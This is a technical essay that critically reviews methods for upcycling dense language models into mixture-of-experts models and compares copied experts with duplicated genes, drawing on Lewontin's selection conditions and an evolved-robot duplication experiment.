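The experts in the third row inherited nothing from the parent's feed-forward layers, yet their model beat the one with exact copies by 1.5 points. It also beat the from-scratch model by 4.4 points, so the inherited attention layers and embeddings must still have helped considerably after 500 billion tokens. Keeping half of the feed-forward knowledge added another 1.4 points, so that knowledge helped too. Exact copies keep all of it but did worst of the four upcycled versions, so exact copying must have a drawback that outweighed the benefit.

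Models that start from identical copies may do worse than Drop-Upcycling because some of their experts are idle, but balancing each layer separately brought those experts into use without raising the scores, at least in the 40-billion-token test. The cause could also be that the copies start out the same. The experiment doesn't exclude a third possibility, that new random units are easier to train than units that have already been trained. One could test this by re-randomizing the same units in all eight copies with the same random numbers, so that half of each copy is new but the copies are still identical. If they did as well as ordinary Drop-Upcycling, the benefit would come from the new random units and not from differences between the copies.

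The noise result also conflicts with other work. Noise added 1.7 points here, but Komatsuzaki, Muennighoff and Liew, with their colleagues, all saw no benefit from it. The amount of noise or the length of training may explain the difference. At the larger size of 8×3.7B, Nakamura and colleagues used an MoE trained from scratch for comparison (though they call it naive upcycling in one sentence of their paper). The larger experiment therefore supports upcycling with re-randomized units, but doesn't show how much re-randomizing added to plain copying.

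Drop-Upcycling's starting weights quite closely match the first stage of the DDC model of gene duplication, in which separate copies also suffer random damage. In the DDC model, though, selection protects the last working version of each part, while Drop-Upcycling leaves to chance whether any copy keeps it. A broken regulatory region also usually stays broken, whereas a re-randomized unit gets a gradient whenever its expert is active and can learn something else.

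### Keeping one copy of the parent intact

Drop-Upcycling had 500 billion training tokens in which to repair the damage it caused. *SPRI* proposes a method for upcycling with far less data and tests it on speech translation. The parent is a speech model with about 0.7 billion parameters, and the upcycled model is trained for one pass over about 6,900 hours of speech. Every fourth feed-forward layer in the language part becomes an MoE layer with eight ordinary experts, two of them active per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In all the methods compared, the shared expert starts as an exact copy of the parent's layer.

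SPRI gives the ordinary experts different pieces of the parent's output matrix W₂. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The steps are:

1. Sort the components of W₂ from strongest to weakest and cut the list into four blocks.
2. Pair up the eight experts and give each pair one block, which serves as its output matrix. The other two matrices are exact copies of the parent's.
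3. Shrink each block until its overall size is a thousandth of W₂'s, then add a little noise so that the two experts in a pair differ.
4. For the first tenth of training, update only the experts' output matrices and the router. After that, train the experts' other matrices too.

At the start, the layer therefore returns the parent's output plus a tiny correction that depends on which experts the router selects.

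The results are averages over translations from English into 15 languages. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. Deviation measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities are from the parent's before training (a KL divergence), so 0 means no change.

| Method | Deviation from the parent | Diversity of the experts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent, trained further | 0 | – | 19.66 |
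| Exact copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

The paper concludes that diversity helps only if the model also stays close to its parent. Results improve as diversity rises across the first three upcycled rows, even though Drop-Upcycling starts much further from the parent than the others. None of the three matches the dense model.

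But why do exact copies deviate from the parent at all? By the paper's own formulas, the selected experts' gate weights sum to 1, so eight exact copies together return F(x). The shared expert returns F(x) as well, and the layer adds the two:

y = F(x) + F(x) = 2F(x)

Exact copying therefore initially doubles the output of every upcycled layer. Noise upcycling has nearly the same problem, and Drop-Upcycling has a version of it. SPRI avoids it because its ordinary experts initially output almost nothing. Part of SPRI's advantage may come from having the right output scale rather than from dividing up the components of W₂. A fairer comparison would correct the scale in the other methods, or give the experts random output matrices with equally small values.

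The 88% diversity in the table follows almost entirely from the design. Different blocks of components from one matrix have a similarity of exactly 0, and experts that share a block have a similarity near 1. Of the 28 possible pairs of experts, 4 share a block, so the design alone gives a diversity of 24/28, or 86%. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so SPRI's tiny corrections count as very diverse although they hardly affect the output.

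SPRI's gains vary widely by language. It beats the dense model by 0.6 BLEU for German and 0.4 for Japanese, but by 3.9 for Latvian and 4.4 for Slovenian. LoRA, a much simpler method, freezes the parent's weights and trains small additions to them. It scored lower than full dense training on average but higher for Latvian, Tamil and Mongolian. So changing the parent less helped for some languages, but this can't explain all of SPRI's gains, since LoRA gained almost nothing for Slovenian.

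SPRI is closer to Ohno's spare copy than to planned subfunctionalization, because the shared expert keeps all the parent's functions. SPRI does give different experts different parts of the parent's matrix, but no expert gives up a function.

### Spreading the router's scores

Another method acts on the router rather than the copies' starting weights. Mirvakhabova, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2025), in *Dirichlet-Prior Shaping*, looked at the scores that routers in upcycled models give to the experts. With three experts, most scores stayed near one third for every input, so the router barely distinguished between the copies. A load-balancing loss did not spread the scores further apart.

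Their remedy is an extra training loss that pushes the scores towards a chosen spread. A Dirichlet distribution describes random sets of shares that sum to 1, and a number αₖ for each expert sets its shape. If every αₖ is 1, all possible sets of shares are equally likely. Smaller values favour lopsided sets, and larger values favour even ones. For each expert k, the method takes the scores that the expert receives from all B tokens in a batch, sorts them from lowest to highest, and computes

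L = λ Σₖ (1/B) Σⱼ [ j/B − Fₖ(pₖ₍ⱼ₎) ]²

Here pₖ₍ⱼ₎ is the expert's j-th lowest score, j/B is the share of tokens with a score no higher than that, and Fₖ is what this share should be under the target distribution. The constant λ sets the strength of the loss.

With four experts and every αₖ equal to 1, the target is Fₖ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³. If every expert scores close to 0.25 on every token, Fₖ stays at about 0.58 while j/B runs from 0 to 1, and the average squared difference is about 0.09 per expert. If the scores match the target, the average is close to 0. Under this target, each expert scores above 0.5 on one token in eight. No two experts can score above 0.5 on the same token, so one expert clearly outscores the others on half of all tokens.

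The loss sets how widely the router's scores vary but has no information about which token belongs with which expert. At first, while the copies are identical and the task gives the router no useful gradient, the loss can only amplify chance differences in those scores. That may be enough to make the copies diverge, because more uneven scores give them more different gradients from the first steps.

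The group tested the idea on models that answer questions about images, built from three language models. They used either four full-width experts with two active, or sixteen quarter-width experts with eight active. Their published averages put two of the seven scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other five on a scale from 0 to 100, so those two hardly count. Recalculated with all seven out of 100, the averages are:

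| Model | Dense | Exact copies | Drop-Upcycling | Shaping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 4 experts | 51.5 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama3.2-1B, 4 experts | 48.0 | 48.6 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Phi3-mini 3.8B, 4 experts | 54.1 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 16 experts | 51.5 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B, 16 experts | 48.0 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 49.4 |

The shaping loss ranks first in all five settings by the original averages. On the common scale, it still leads with full-width experts, though its lead over another balancing method for Phi3-mini is only 0.03 points. Drop-Upcycling does better with narrow experts. Much of the gain for Qwen2 with four experts comes from a single test, VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The group lacked the resources to repeat all its runs with different random seeds, so differences of a few tenths mean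 little. Still, both ways of separating the copies beat plain copying in every row.

The same loss can also assign types of token to particular experts in advance. For Llama3.2-1B with four experts, Mirvakhabova and colleagues set α to 1.25 for two experts and 0.75 for the other two on image tokens, and reversed these values for text tokens. On average, this gives the favoured pair 62.5% of the score. The recalculated average was 50.4, compared with 49.8 when α was equal for all experts. Assigning image and text tokens strictly to separate experts during warm-up gave 48.3, and favouring a different expert for each group of training tasks gave 48.8.

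Gene duplication has no counterpart to this planned division of functions, since nothing assigns functions to gene copies before they mutate. The result is still relevant to adaptive conflict. A mild separation helped with images and text, which may well require conflicting changes to the same layer, but it did not help with the task groups, which may have much in common.

### Experts with separate histories

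Engineers can also make the copies differ before combining them into one model. In Branch-Train-MiX, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, several copies of a dense model train separately on different kinds of data. Their feed-forward layers then become the experts of one MoE. The method averages the copies' other weights, including their attention layers, then adds a router and trains the combined model further.

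The closest biological parallel is allopolyploidy, in which a hybrid keeps the full gene sets of both parent species. Bread wheat, for example, carries gene sets from three ancestral grasses. In both cases, copies of one ancestral gene or layer change separately in different surroundings and then work side by side. The comparison fails for the attention layers, which are averaged, whereas a hybrid plant keeps each parent's version of a gene. *BAM! Just Like That* is closer to biology because it also keeps the specialists' attention weights as separate experts. It reports better results than earlier methods for the same data and compute, with seed models of 590 million to 2 billion parameters.

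Training several specialists takes a lot of data. *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging* (2024) needs less because it builds its experts from checkpoints saved during a single training run. Each later checkpoint descends from the earlier ones, rather than branching separately from a common ancestor.

Results for Branch-Train-MiX are mixed. In *SPRI*, it does worse than the dense model at speech translation. Mirvakhabova and colleagues tested it on the image questions with Llama3.2-1B. Its recalculated average was 49.1, compared with 48.6 for exact copies and 49.8 for their own method, which needs no specialists. They suggest that separately trained experts may specialize in ways that don't suit a router, and can't learn from each other.

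*DivMoE* extends the idea to narrower experts. It trains four copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one each on mathematics, code, academic text and web text, using 10 billion tokens per copy. It then cuts each specialist's feed-forward layer into two slices, which gives eight experts in four groups. The router first finds the higher-scoring slice in each group and then selects the two best groups, so a token's two experts always come from different specialists. The model from each method in the comparison was then trained on another 500 billion tokens.

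| Method | Experts | Average on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Narrow | 22.2% |
| Drop-Upcycling | Narrow | 23.2% |
| Drop-Upcycling | Full-width | 50.2% |
| He and colleagues' method, one parent | Narrow | 51.1% |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Full-width | 51.6% |
| DivMoE without its routing rule | Narrow | 52.5% |
| DivMoE | Narrow | 55.6% |

Separately trained specialists scored 1.4 points higher than experts sliced from a single parent model (52.5% against 51.1%), though they had also trained on 8% more tokens in total. The choice of routing rule made a difference of 3.1 points. If these figures are typical, how the router combines the experts matters more than how different they are at the start.

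The paper justifies the rule by arguing that slices of one specialist perform similar transformations, so selecting both would be redundant. This can't be true of the starting weights, because the two slices contain different hidden units and together make up the specialist's complete layer. The rule therefore forbids the only selection that would reproduce a specialist exactly. It also allows a token to get the first slice of two specialists and the second slice of neither, the same imbalance that virtual groups were meant to prevent. Since the rule still improved the scores, its benefit must have come from the long training, when the slices had time to change.

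(Some of the paper's numbers don't fit together. It gives the full model 49.0% on the programming test HumanEval in one table and 25.6% in another, so its smaller differences deserve caution.)

### Why narrow experts collapsed

The most dramatic result in *DivMoE* is the fall of Drop-Upcycling from 50.2% to 23.2%. The paper presents this as a general flaw, claiming that narrow experts from a single parent make routing collapse and that only experts from several domains can prevent it. Its own table contradicts this claim, because He and colleagues' method also makes narrow experts from a single parent, without any added differences, and reached 51.1%.

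That method uses virtual groups and weight scaling to reproduce the parent's function at the start, which plain slicing does not do. The collapse is therefore more likely to come from losing that function than from a lack of diversity. In He and colleagues' tests, the loss never recovered after slicing without these corrections, and re-randomizing the slices would make the problem worse.

Mirvakhabova and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used Drop-Upcycling in two models with sixteen narrow experts and found no collapse. In both models, Drop-Upcycling did better than exact copies. The researchers set up the narrow experts with virtual groups, and their models also have shared experts.

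However, this explanation doesn't fully account for the collapse. Re-randomizing could at most have erased the feed-forward layers, and Nakamura and colleagues found that the rest of the parent was worth more than four points by itself. The collapsed model should have kept that advantage over a from-scratch model, but after 500 billion tokens it was only one point ahead. The cause could be unsuitable training settings or an error in how the slices were put together.

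### Copying experts that already differ

In all the methods so far, the parent is dense. Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Upcycling*, start from a model that is already an MoE and add experts to it partway through training. Dwivedi and colleagues work at Amazon, and their aim is to save computation, because an MoE with fewer experts trains faster. Their procedure is:

1. Train an MoE with E experts per layer for part of the planned run.
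2. Copy the experts until there are mE of them. The group tested only m = 2.
3. Give each copy the router weights of its original, plus a little noise in its bias.
4. Continue training with the same number of active experts per token.

After 380 billion tokens of training, their largest model grew from 32 to 64 experts per layer and from about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared it with a model that had 32 experts throughout and one that had 64 throughout.

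| Further training | Measure | 32 experts | 32, then 64 | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 billion tokens | Loss | 1.339 | 1.305 | 1.308 |
| | Average on 11 tests | 48.5 | 52.1 | 53.4 |
| 380 billion tokens | Loss | 1.301 | 1.263 | 1.267 |
| | Average on 11 tests | 52.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

The group reports a 32% saving in processor time for the shorter run, where the losses matched but the average test score was 1.3 points lower. In the longer run the scores nearly matched, but the model spent more of its training at full size. Based on the paper's step times (about 2.2 seconds with 32 experts and 4.2 with 64), the saving in the longer run should be about 24%.

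When a router picks two experts per token, copying every expert can displace the second choice. In the earlier Mixtral example, the router picked expert 3 with a score of 2.0 and expert 6 with 0.9. If every expert gets a copy with nearly the same score, expert 3 and its copy take both places, and the layer returns E₃(x) instead of 0.75 E₃(x) + 0.25 E₆(x). This may be why the training loss rose from 1.32 to 1.38 on expansion. It could also make the copies diverge more slowly, since they would initially process mostly the same tokens.

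Dwivedi and colleagues also tried copying some experts more often than others. Their best rule ranks the experts by the squared length of their gradient, ‖gₑ‖², and copies the highest-ranked ones. They call this utility, but a large gradient shows that changing an expert's weights would affect the loss, not that the expert is useful now. In a smaller model with about 1 billion parameters, copying all experts equally often closed 8% of the loss gap between 32 and 64 experts in the shortest run, and copying by gradient closed 26%. In the longest run, they closed 78% and 98%. (Two of the paper's tables give different lengths for what appear to be the same runs.) The difference in loss between the two methods was about 0.01 in both runs. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the advantage of copying by gradient as narrowing with more training, but this is true only of the ratio between the percentages.

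The ranking would miss an expert like the parent in the earlier toy case, whose total gradient is zero because the gradients from two tokens cancel. Such an expert stands to gain the most from duplication. In a real batch, opposing gradients rarely cancel exactly, so the ranking probably detects some of these conflicts. Measuring how much the gradient varies from token to token should detect them better.

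Repeated duplication is common in biology, and it produces the same pattern of descent as expanding an MoE. Later duplications of hemoglobin's alpha and beta genes produced further globin genes, so some members of the family are more closely related than others. An expanded MoE likewise contains pairs of copies among experts that are already distinct. Copying by gradient also resembles the amplification step in the innovation-amplification-divergence model. In that model, however, the extra gene copies help immediately, whereas an MoE with a fixed number of active experts gets no more output from a second copy, which can only become valuable by changing.

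This experiment is the clearest evidence that starting with identical copies is not a handicap in itself. When the small model expanded after about 13%, 25% or 38% of a fixed training run, its copied experts started out identical, yet it ended with the same measured loss as a model that had 64 experts from the beginning. Expanding after 5% of the run closed only 81% of the gap, perhaps because the experts were not yet worth copying.

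The group also compared the two kinds of upcycling, with one active expert per token. For a target of 4 experts, doubling an existing MoE gave a loss of 3.061 and copying a dense layer gave 3.087. For 32 experts, the losses were 2.808 and 3.049. Copying one layer 32 times evidently gives a much higher loss than copying 16 different experts once each. However, the MoE parents also had an advantage because they used more parameters than the dense parent before copying.

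### How long there is to recover

Dwivedi and colleagues also tried ten ways of altering the copied experts, including noise, a version of Drop-Upcycling and changes based on singular values, and ten ways of altering the router. Most did worse than plain copying, and none beat it by more than 0.001 in loss. Across 65 runs, those with lower loss just after expansion usually had lower loss at the end (a rank correlation of 0.80). Altering the copies raised the initial loss, and training did not make up for it.

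This seems to directly contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who gained nearly three points by re-randomizing half of each copy. The results differ even more for completely random experts. These beat exact copies in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, but when Dwivedi and colleagues made their 32 new experts random, the loss was 2.963 even after the longest run, worse than the 2.809 of a model that had never expanded.

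Some of the difference comes from the starting points. Eight copies of a dense layer are identical unless a method changes them. Dwivedi and colleagues started with experts that already differed, and each had only one duplicate to diverge from, so extra variety helped less. Their random experts also had to compete with trained ones in the same layer, while Nakamura and colleagues' random experts all started untrained.

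The other part is probably time. Re-randomizing a unit has a one-off cost, because the model has to learn again what the unit did. Any benefit from more varied experts builds up gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the damage sets a model back by 20 billion tokens and that its experts then learn 10% more per token. After D billion tokens, it draws level with exact copies when

1.1 × (D − 20) = D

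which gives D = 220. A team with 50 billion tokens should leave the copies alone, and a team with 500 billion should damage them. Komatsuzaki and colleagues' models fit this picture, since those with random experts needed a long time to catch up with the copied ones.

Dwivedi and colleagues' theory has a similar feature. They derive a limit on how far the expanded model's average loss can exceed that of a model with all its experts from the start:

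excess ≤ s · (L_small − L_large) + (d_copy² − d_random²) / (2H)

L_small and L_large are the best losses that the smaller and larger models could reach. H is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, and s is the share of H that falls before the expansion. d_copy and d_random are the distances from the new experts' starting weights to the best possible weights when the experts start as copies and when they start at random. Copying helps if d_copy is smaller than d_random, but the distance term shrinks as H grows, so the starting point matters less in a longer run.

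The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley and every downhill path leads to the bottom. The loss of a neural network isn't convex. The assumption also rules out the problem that diversity is supposed to solve, because in a convex problem identical copies could not get stuck somewhere worse than different ones. The formula therefore explains why the damage fades, but not why making the copies different might help.

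Exact copies don't always do best in short training. Mirvakhabova and colleagues write that Drop-Upcycling usually helps only after extensive training, yet in their own short runs it beat exact copies in all five settings, though in one the margin was very small. It also beat them in *SPRI*'s speech translation, where data was scarce. Both experiments used shared experts, which in SPRI's case were intact copies of the parent's layers. A model can better withstand damage to its other experts if one always keeps working. Dwivedi and colleagues used no shared experts, and in their experiments damaging the copies never improved results.

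SPRI itself seems to escape the trade-off, with experts that differ in direction and a model that stays close to its parent. But the trade-off returns in the size of the corrections. The router learns from differences between the experts' outputs, and SPRI begins with outputs about a thousandth of their usual size, so its signal for choosing between experts is very weak at first. Larger corrections would give the router more to work with and move the model further from its parent. (The optimizer partly offsets this by scaling up the steps of weights that have small gradients.)

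Nakamura and colleagues varied r for models trained on 500 billion tokens and found that r = 0.5 worked better than r = 1.0 or exact copies. If the amount of further training determines the best r, repeating that sweep at, say, 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens should show the best r rising with the length of training. At each length, the best r should be lower for a parent that was trained for longer, because the model would have more to relearn.

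## Whether copied experts are inherited and selected as genes are

Biologists explain what happens to duplicated genes by mutation, drift and natural selection, whereas copied experts change through training. The results may still look alike, but an explanation that relies on selection applies to experts only if something selects them too.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions, none of which is restricted to living things. The members of a population must differ from each other. These differences must lead some members to survive or reproduce more than others. Offspring must also tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

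The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats conditions like these as a minimum in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), and asks how closely a case resembles the clearest examples of selection. The resemblance depends, for instance, on how accurate the copying is, whether members of the population succeed because of their own features or by luck, and whether one member's success reduces another's. He also accepts members that can't copy themselves, such as genes, which need the machinery of a cell. He calls these scaffolded reproducers. So experts aren't disqualified just because an engineer's script copies them.

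In ordinary upcycling, the experts start without any variation, and training soon provides it. The copying is perfectly accurate. But Lewontin's condition on inheritance concerns differences between parents, and biologists measure it as the slope of a line relating offspring to parents:

slope = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent)

All the full-width experts in an upcycled layer have the same parent, so the variance among parents is zero and the slope of a parent-offspring regression is undefined. The experts inherit the parent's weights, but with only one parent, we can't test whether better parents produce better offspring.

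Copied experts do not undergo differential reproduction, in which some variants leave more copies than others. An expert that receives more tokens gets more updates, but training does not copy it, so a layer that starts with eight experts still has eight afterwards. Even if we counted tokens as success, much of an expert's early success would be luck, because the randomly initialized router sends different numbers of tokens to identical copies.

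### Copying some experts and deleting others

Engineers could supply the missing condition by repeatedly copying useful experts and removing the others. Parts of this procedure already exist. When Dwivedi and colleagues expand an MoE from 32 to 64 experts, they can fill the 32 new places with copies of the highest-ranked experts. The experts thus compete for the new places, but none is removed, and the expansion happens only once. The ranking adapts scores developed for pruning, which deletes low-scoring experts, and the group describes pruning as a natural complement to its method.

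*EMO* (2026) expands an MoE in several stages, with training after each. If engineers also ranked and pruned the experts at every stage, the process would meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Suppose a layer has eight experts, and in each round engineers delete the worst four, copy the best four and train the result. After three rounds, all eight could descend from a single expert.

The closest existing method is MASS, which Park and Park (2025), in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, designed to find a suitable number of experts automatically. During the first tenth of training, it repeats these steps:

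1. Track the length of each expert's gradient, and flag an expert if its gradient grows significantly.
2. Compare the flagged expert's gradient with its weights. If their cosine similarity is within 0.001 of zero, copy the expert together with its router weights.
3. Give the copy the full gradient, and give the original only the part of the gradient that points along its existing weights.
4. After adding the next expert, switch the earlier copy off for a moment. If the loss doesn't rise, delete it.

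An extra penalty pushes the router weights of the two copies apart. Expansion stops when the layer reaches a maximum size or when enough copies have failed the test.

The third step closely follows Ohno's account of duplicated genes. For the matrix that passed the similarity test, the original receives at most a thousandth of the gradient's length, so it barely changes in that update while its copy is free to move. The fourth step then deletes copies that turn out to be useless. On artificial language data, five runs ended with an average of 12.4 experts, close to the number beyond which extra experts brought ordinary MoEs little benefit. (MASS also lets the number of active experts vary by token, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of copying and deleting.)

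The similarity test may not detect much, however. Two unrelated directions would pass it about two thirds of the time for a matrix with a million weights, and nearly always for larger matrices. In large models, the growth of the gradient would then largely determine which experts MASS copies.

### What the ranking rewards

Selection produces more of whatever leads to copying, which may not be what engineers want. Both MASS and the best ranking that Dwivedi and colleagues found rely on gradient size, so neither would copy an expert that already handles its tokens perfectly. This makes sense if the aim is to add capacity where the model performs poorly, but it differs from breeding the best performers.

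The size of the gradient also depends on how an expert's weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the output. For example, doubling a SwiGLU expert's weights in V and halving those in W₂ halves the gradient for V and doubles the gradient for W₂. If each matrix's gradient had a squared length of 1 before the change, the total would rise from 2 to 4.25. An expert could therefore receive extra copies because of how its weights are scaled.

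A highly ranked expert would not pass its rank on to its copies either, and they would rank lower, at least at first. If two identical copies share the original's work evenly, each receives about half the gradient, so the squared length of its gradient is about a quarter of the original's. Biologists call a similar pattern negative frequency dependence, where a type does worse as it becomes more common. This pattern tends to preserve variety, so one lineage might not take over as easily under repeated copying by gradient as in the example with eight experts.

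*DPMA* (2026), which proposes a method for compressing MoEs, distinguishes three ways of removing an expert. Pruning discards its weights and stops the router from selecting it. Merging instead combines its weights with those of surviving experts. Absorption keeps the removed expert's slot available to the router, but surviving experts process the tokens sent there.

A merged expert's weights are a blend of the weights of two or more parent experts. If two experts differ from the layer's average in independent ways and by similar amounts, averaging them halves the variance. Repeated merging therefore uses up the variation that selection needs. Genetic inheritance largely preserves variation because organisms pass on separate versions of a gene without averaging them.

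An engineer does the selecting in all these methods, directly or by choosing a rule. MASS uses a fixed test, whereas in *DPMA* gradient descent determines what is kept within a set budget. Selection by humans can still meet Lewontin's conditions, as animal breeding does. But unlike a breeder, who can see the whole animal, a rule for copying experts acts only on the quantity it measures.

### One network and no population

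A new version of a gene competes with other versions of that gene in other organisms, and spreads if its carriers leave more offspring. Paralogs in the same genome usually don't compete to replace each other. The equivalent of competition between gene versions would be many upcycled models with different versions of, say, expert 3 in block 10, with engineers copying some versions more often than others. Engineers train several models and choose the best, but they often carry over the training recipe rather than the weights to the next experiment.

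Upcycling trains a single model, so it has no counterpart to population size or genetic drift. The rule that a new neutral mutation has a 1 in 2N chance of spreading to the whole population therefore doesn't apply, and we can't use an upcycled model to test whether subfunctionalization matters more in small populations.

Batch size is only partly analogous to population size. Increasing either reduces random changes. In a population of size N, drift changes the frequency p of a gene version by a random amount with variance p(1 − p)/2N per generation, and the variance of a gradient estimated from B independently sampled tokens is proportional to 1/B. But drift changes how common each version is and can eliminate one completely, while gradient noise slightly shifts the only existing version of the weights.

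Training also assigns credit differently from natural selection. Selection acts on organisms, so a harmful mutation can spread along with a useful one in the same genome. Training computes a separate gradient of the whole model's loss for each active weight, so a copied expert doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. This largely removes Ohno's dilemma, in which a duplicate gene must improve before it decays.

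The DDC model's arithmetic doesn't apply to copied experts either, because it assumes that losses are random. If an expert stops receiving code, training on prose may overwrite what it learned about code. Such losses could still leave two experts with complementary abilities, but the losses would depend on which tokens each expert receives.

Experts in a neural network don't reproduce separately, but parts can specialize without doing so. *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor* (Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner, 2012) includes among its examples the varied limbs of arthropods, which have no offspring of their own, as well as specialized cell types and enzymes that diverged after gene duplication.

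Copying can produce organized structure without any selection. Solé and Fernández, in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?*, modelled a growing network of interacting proteins. At each step, the model copies a random protein with all its links, deletes each of the copy's links with some probability and occasionally adds new ones. If the deletion probability is above one half, the average number of links per protein stays limited as the network grows. When the probability is close to one half, the network divides into modules much like those in real protein networks, although its proteins have no functions that selection could favour.

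Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, object that neutral models of this kind can explain how modules first appear but not why they persist where a less modular structure would work better. They also cite evidence that most of the proteins that control genes in *E. coli* came from other organisms rather than from duplication. The objection matters less for an MoE, because engineers decide in advance that the layer will consist of separate experts. The network model is still a good reason not to treat a pattern of specialization as evidence of selection.

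### Regulation that the parent never had

The router comes closest to a gene's regulatory regions, since it determines when an expert is active. But a dense layer processes every token. It can have several functions, as in the toy case with tokens A and B, but it has no separate regulatory regions for its copies to divide. The router must create a division that didn't exist in the parent, which rules out subfunctionalization in the strict sense of the DDC model.

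Ordinary upcycled experts resemble genes that a cell has copied through RNA, which usually lack their original regulatory regions at the new location. Such a gene becomes active only if suitable regulatory DNA is nearby or evolves later. An upcycled expert starts with the parent's weights but depends on a new router, whose weights are usually random. When engineers expand an existing MoE, however, they can copy each expert's router weights along with the expert, as both Dwivedi and colleagues and Park and Park do. This is closer to duplicating a gene together with its regulatory regions.

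Each copy of a gene mostly has its own regulatory regions, so a mutation in one copy's regions usually doesn't change the other copy's activity. An expert's router score, however, matters only relative to the other experts' scores. If training raises expert 5's score for some tokens, expert 2 can lose those tokens even though its own weights and score haven't changed. We therefore can't explain why an expert is idle by examining that expert alone.

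The router and the experts also train together, whereas a geneticist can often hold a gene's coding part fixed and study changes in its regulation. To separate the two in an MoE, researchers would have to freeze the router for part of training and the experts for another part. If an upcycled model's experts still diverged under a frozen router, that would show how much of the division comes from the initial routing.

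### Copying a whole set at once

Komatsuzaki and colleagues' method copies every chosen feed-forward layer at the same time. This is closer to duplicating a whole genome than a single gene, though the new model still has only one copy of each attention layer.

All the copies in an ordinary upcycled layer of full-width experts split at once, so their family tree is a star, with every branch starting at the same point. If two of these experts are unusually similar, the cause must be training rather than a later split, perhaps because they received similar tokens or because neither changed much. With genes, a biologist who finds that two of eight related copies are unusually similar may infer that they separated later than the rest.

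Force and colleagues could ask why both copies of a duplicated gene survived, because mutations could have destroyed one. An upcycled model keeps every expert by design, useful or not, so researchers have to test what each expert contributes rather than count how many remain.

### Duplicated modules in evolved robots

No published work seems to compare sparse upcycling itself with gene duplication. Jiang and colleagues call the parent of Marco-MoE an "ancestral dense model", but the term alone is not a biological comparison. The comparison has to draw on two literatures, one on copied experts and one on duplicated genes.

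Researchers have applied gene duplication to other artificial systems, though. In 1995 John Koza added gene duplication and deletion to a method for evolving computer programs. According to *gene duplications drive the evolution of complex traits and regulation*, he found that this made the programs easier to evolve and the solutions simpler. *EIGEN* (2018) uses duplication as a mutation in an evolutionary search for neural network designs. It copies whole blocks of layers because a block may contain a useful structure that the search has already found.

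The most relevant experiment long predates upcycling. In *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000) evolved small neural networks to control a simulated robot. The robot had to find cylindrical objects in an arena, pick them up, carry them to the wall and drop them outside. Its network had seven sensor inputs and four outputs, one for each of its two wheels, one for picking up objects and one for releasing them.

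The group compared three designs:

- A plain network had one module for each output.
- A hardwired modular network had two modules for each output from the beginning, with independent random weights.
- A duplication-based network began with one module for each output, and a rare mutation could add an exact copy of it.

When there were two modules, each had a small selector unit that computed a score from the sensor inputs. The module with the higher score controlled the output, much as a top-1 router selects one expert. The hardwired and duplication-based designs differed in roughly the same way as from-scratch and upcycled MoEs.

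Each population had 100 robots. After every generation, the 20 best robots each left five offspring with random mutations. The group ran this process for 1,000 generations and repeated it ten times for each design. The robots did not learn during their lives, so their networks improved only through mutation and selection.

Both modular designs eventually outperformed the plain network, and did about equally well. Halving the duplication rate from 0.04% to 0.02% eliminated the duplication-based design's advantage over the plain network.

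The modular designs differed in how they divided the work. Calabretta and colleagues tested whether the choice of modules depended on the robot's current task, which was either looking for an object or looking for a wall where it could release one. They found a significant relationship in all ten duplication runs but only five of the ten hardwired runs. The count of five appears to depend on a strict threshold, since seven hardwired runs would pass the usual 5% test with four module choices as predictors. The chi-squared statistics, which are larger for closer relationships, are more convincing, with a median of about 232 in the duplication runs and 19 in the hardwired runs.

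### How the modules came to specialize

The group traced the ancestors of the best robot in one run to find out how duplication had led to specialization. The module for the left wheel was the last to duplicate.

| Generation | Mutation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 329 | The module duplicates | None, because the copies are identical |
| 330 | Two weights in one selector change | The copies mostly take turns, depending on whether the robot is carrying an object |
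| 331 | A motor weight in one copy rises from 4.04 to 4.67 | Performance improves |
| 332 | Two more selector weights change | The robot switches modules whenever it picks up or releases an object |

In generation 330, the modules already handled different situations but responded identically, so swapping them made no difference. In generation 331, giving the new motor weight to the other copy reduced performance, so each module had become suited to its own situation.

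This also reveals a weakness in the chi-squared test, which measures which module is in control and could give a high value for two identical modules, like those in generation 330. The ten runs therefore establish only a strong division of inputs. The swap test supports functional specialization directly, but the group reports it for only one lineage.

The proposed explanation is that changes to the selector are harmless while the two modules are identical. The selector can therefore reach a useful division of work between them by chance, and selection can then improve each module for its part. If the modules differ from the start, changing which one is in control immediately changes the robot's behaviour, often for the worse.

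The result is the opposite of what *Drop-Upcycling* reports, where the from-scratch MoE routed text by domain and the naively upcycled one did not. The way the networks change may explain this. Random mutations alter a robot's selector whether or not they have any effect on performance. In an MoE with normalized gate weights, the router gets no task gradient while its experts are identical. The same neutrality that lets a selector explore can leave a router without guidance. (The MoE's balancing loss and its much larger number of possible divisions could matter as well.)

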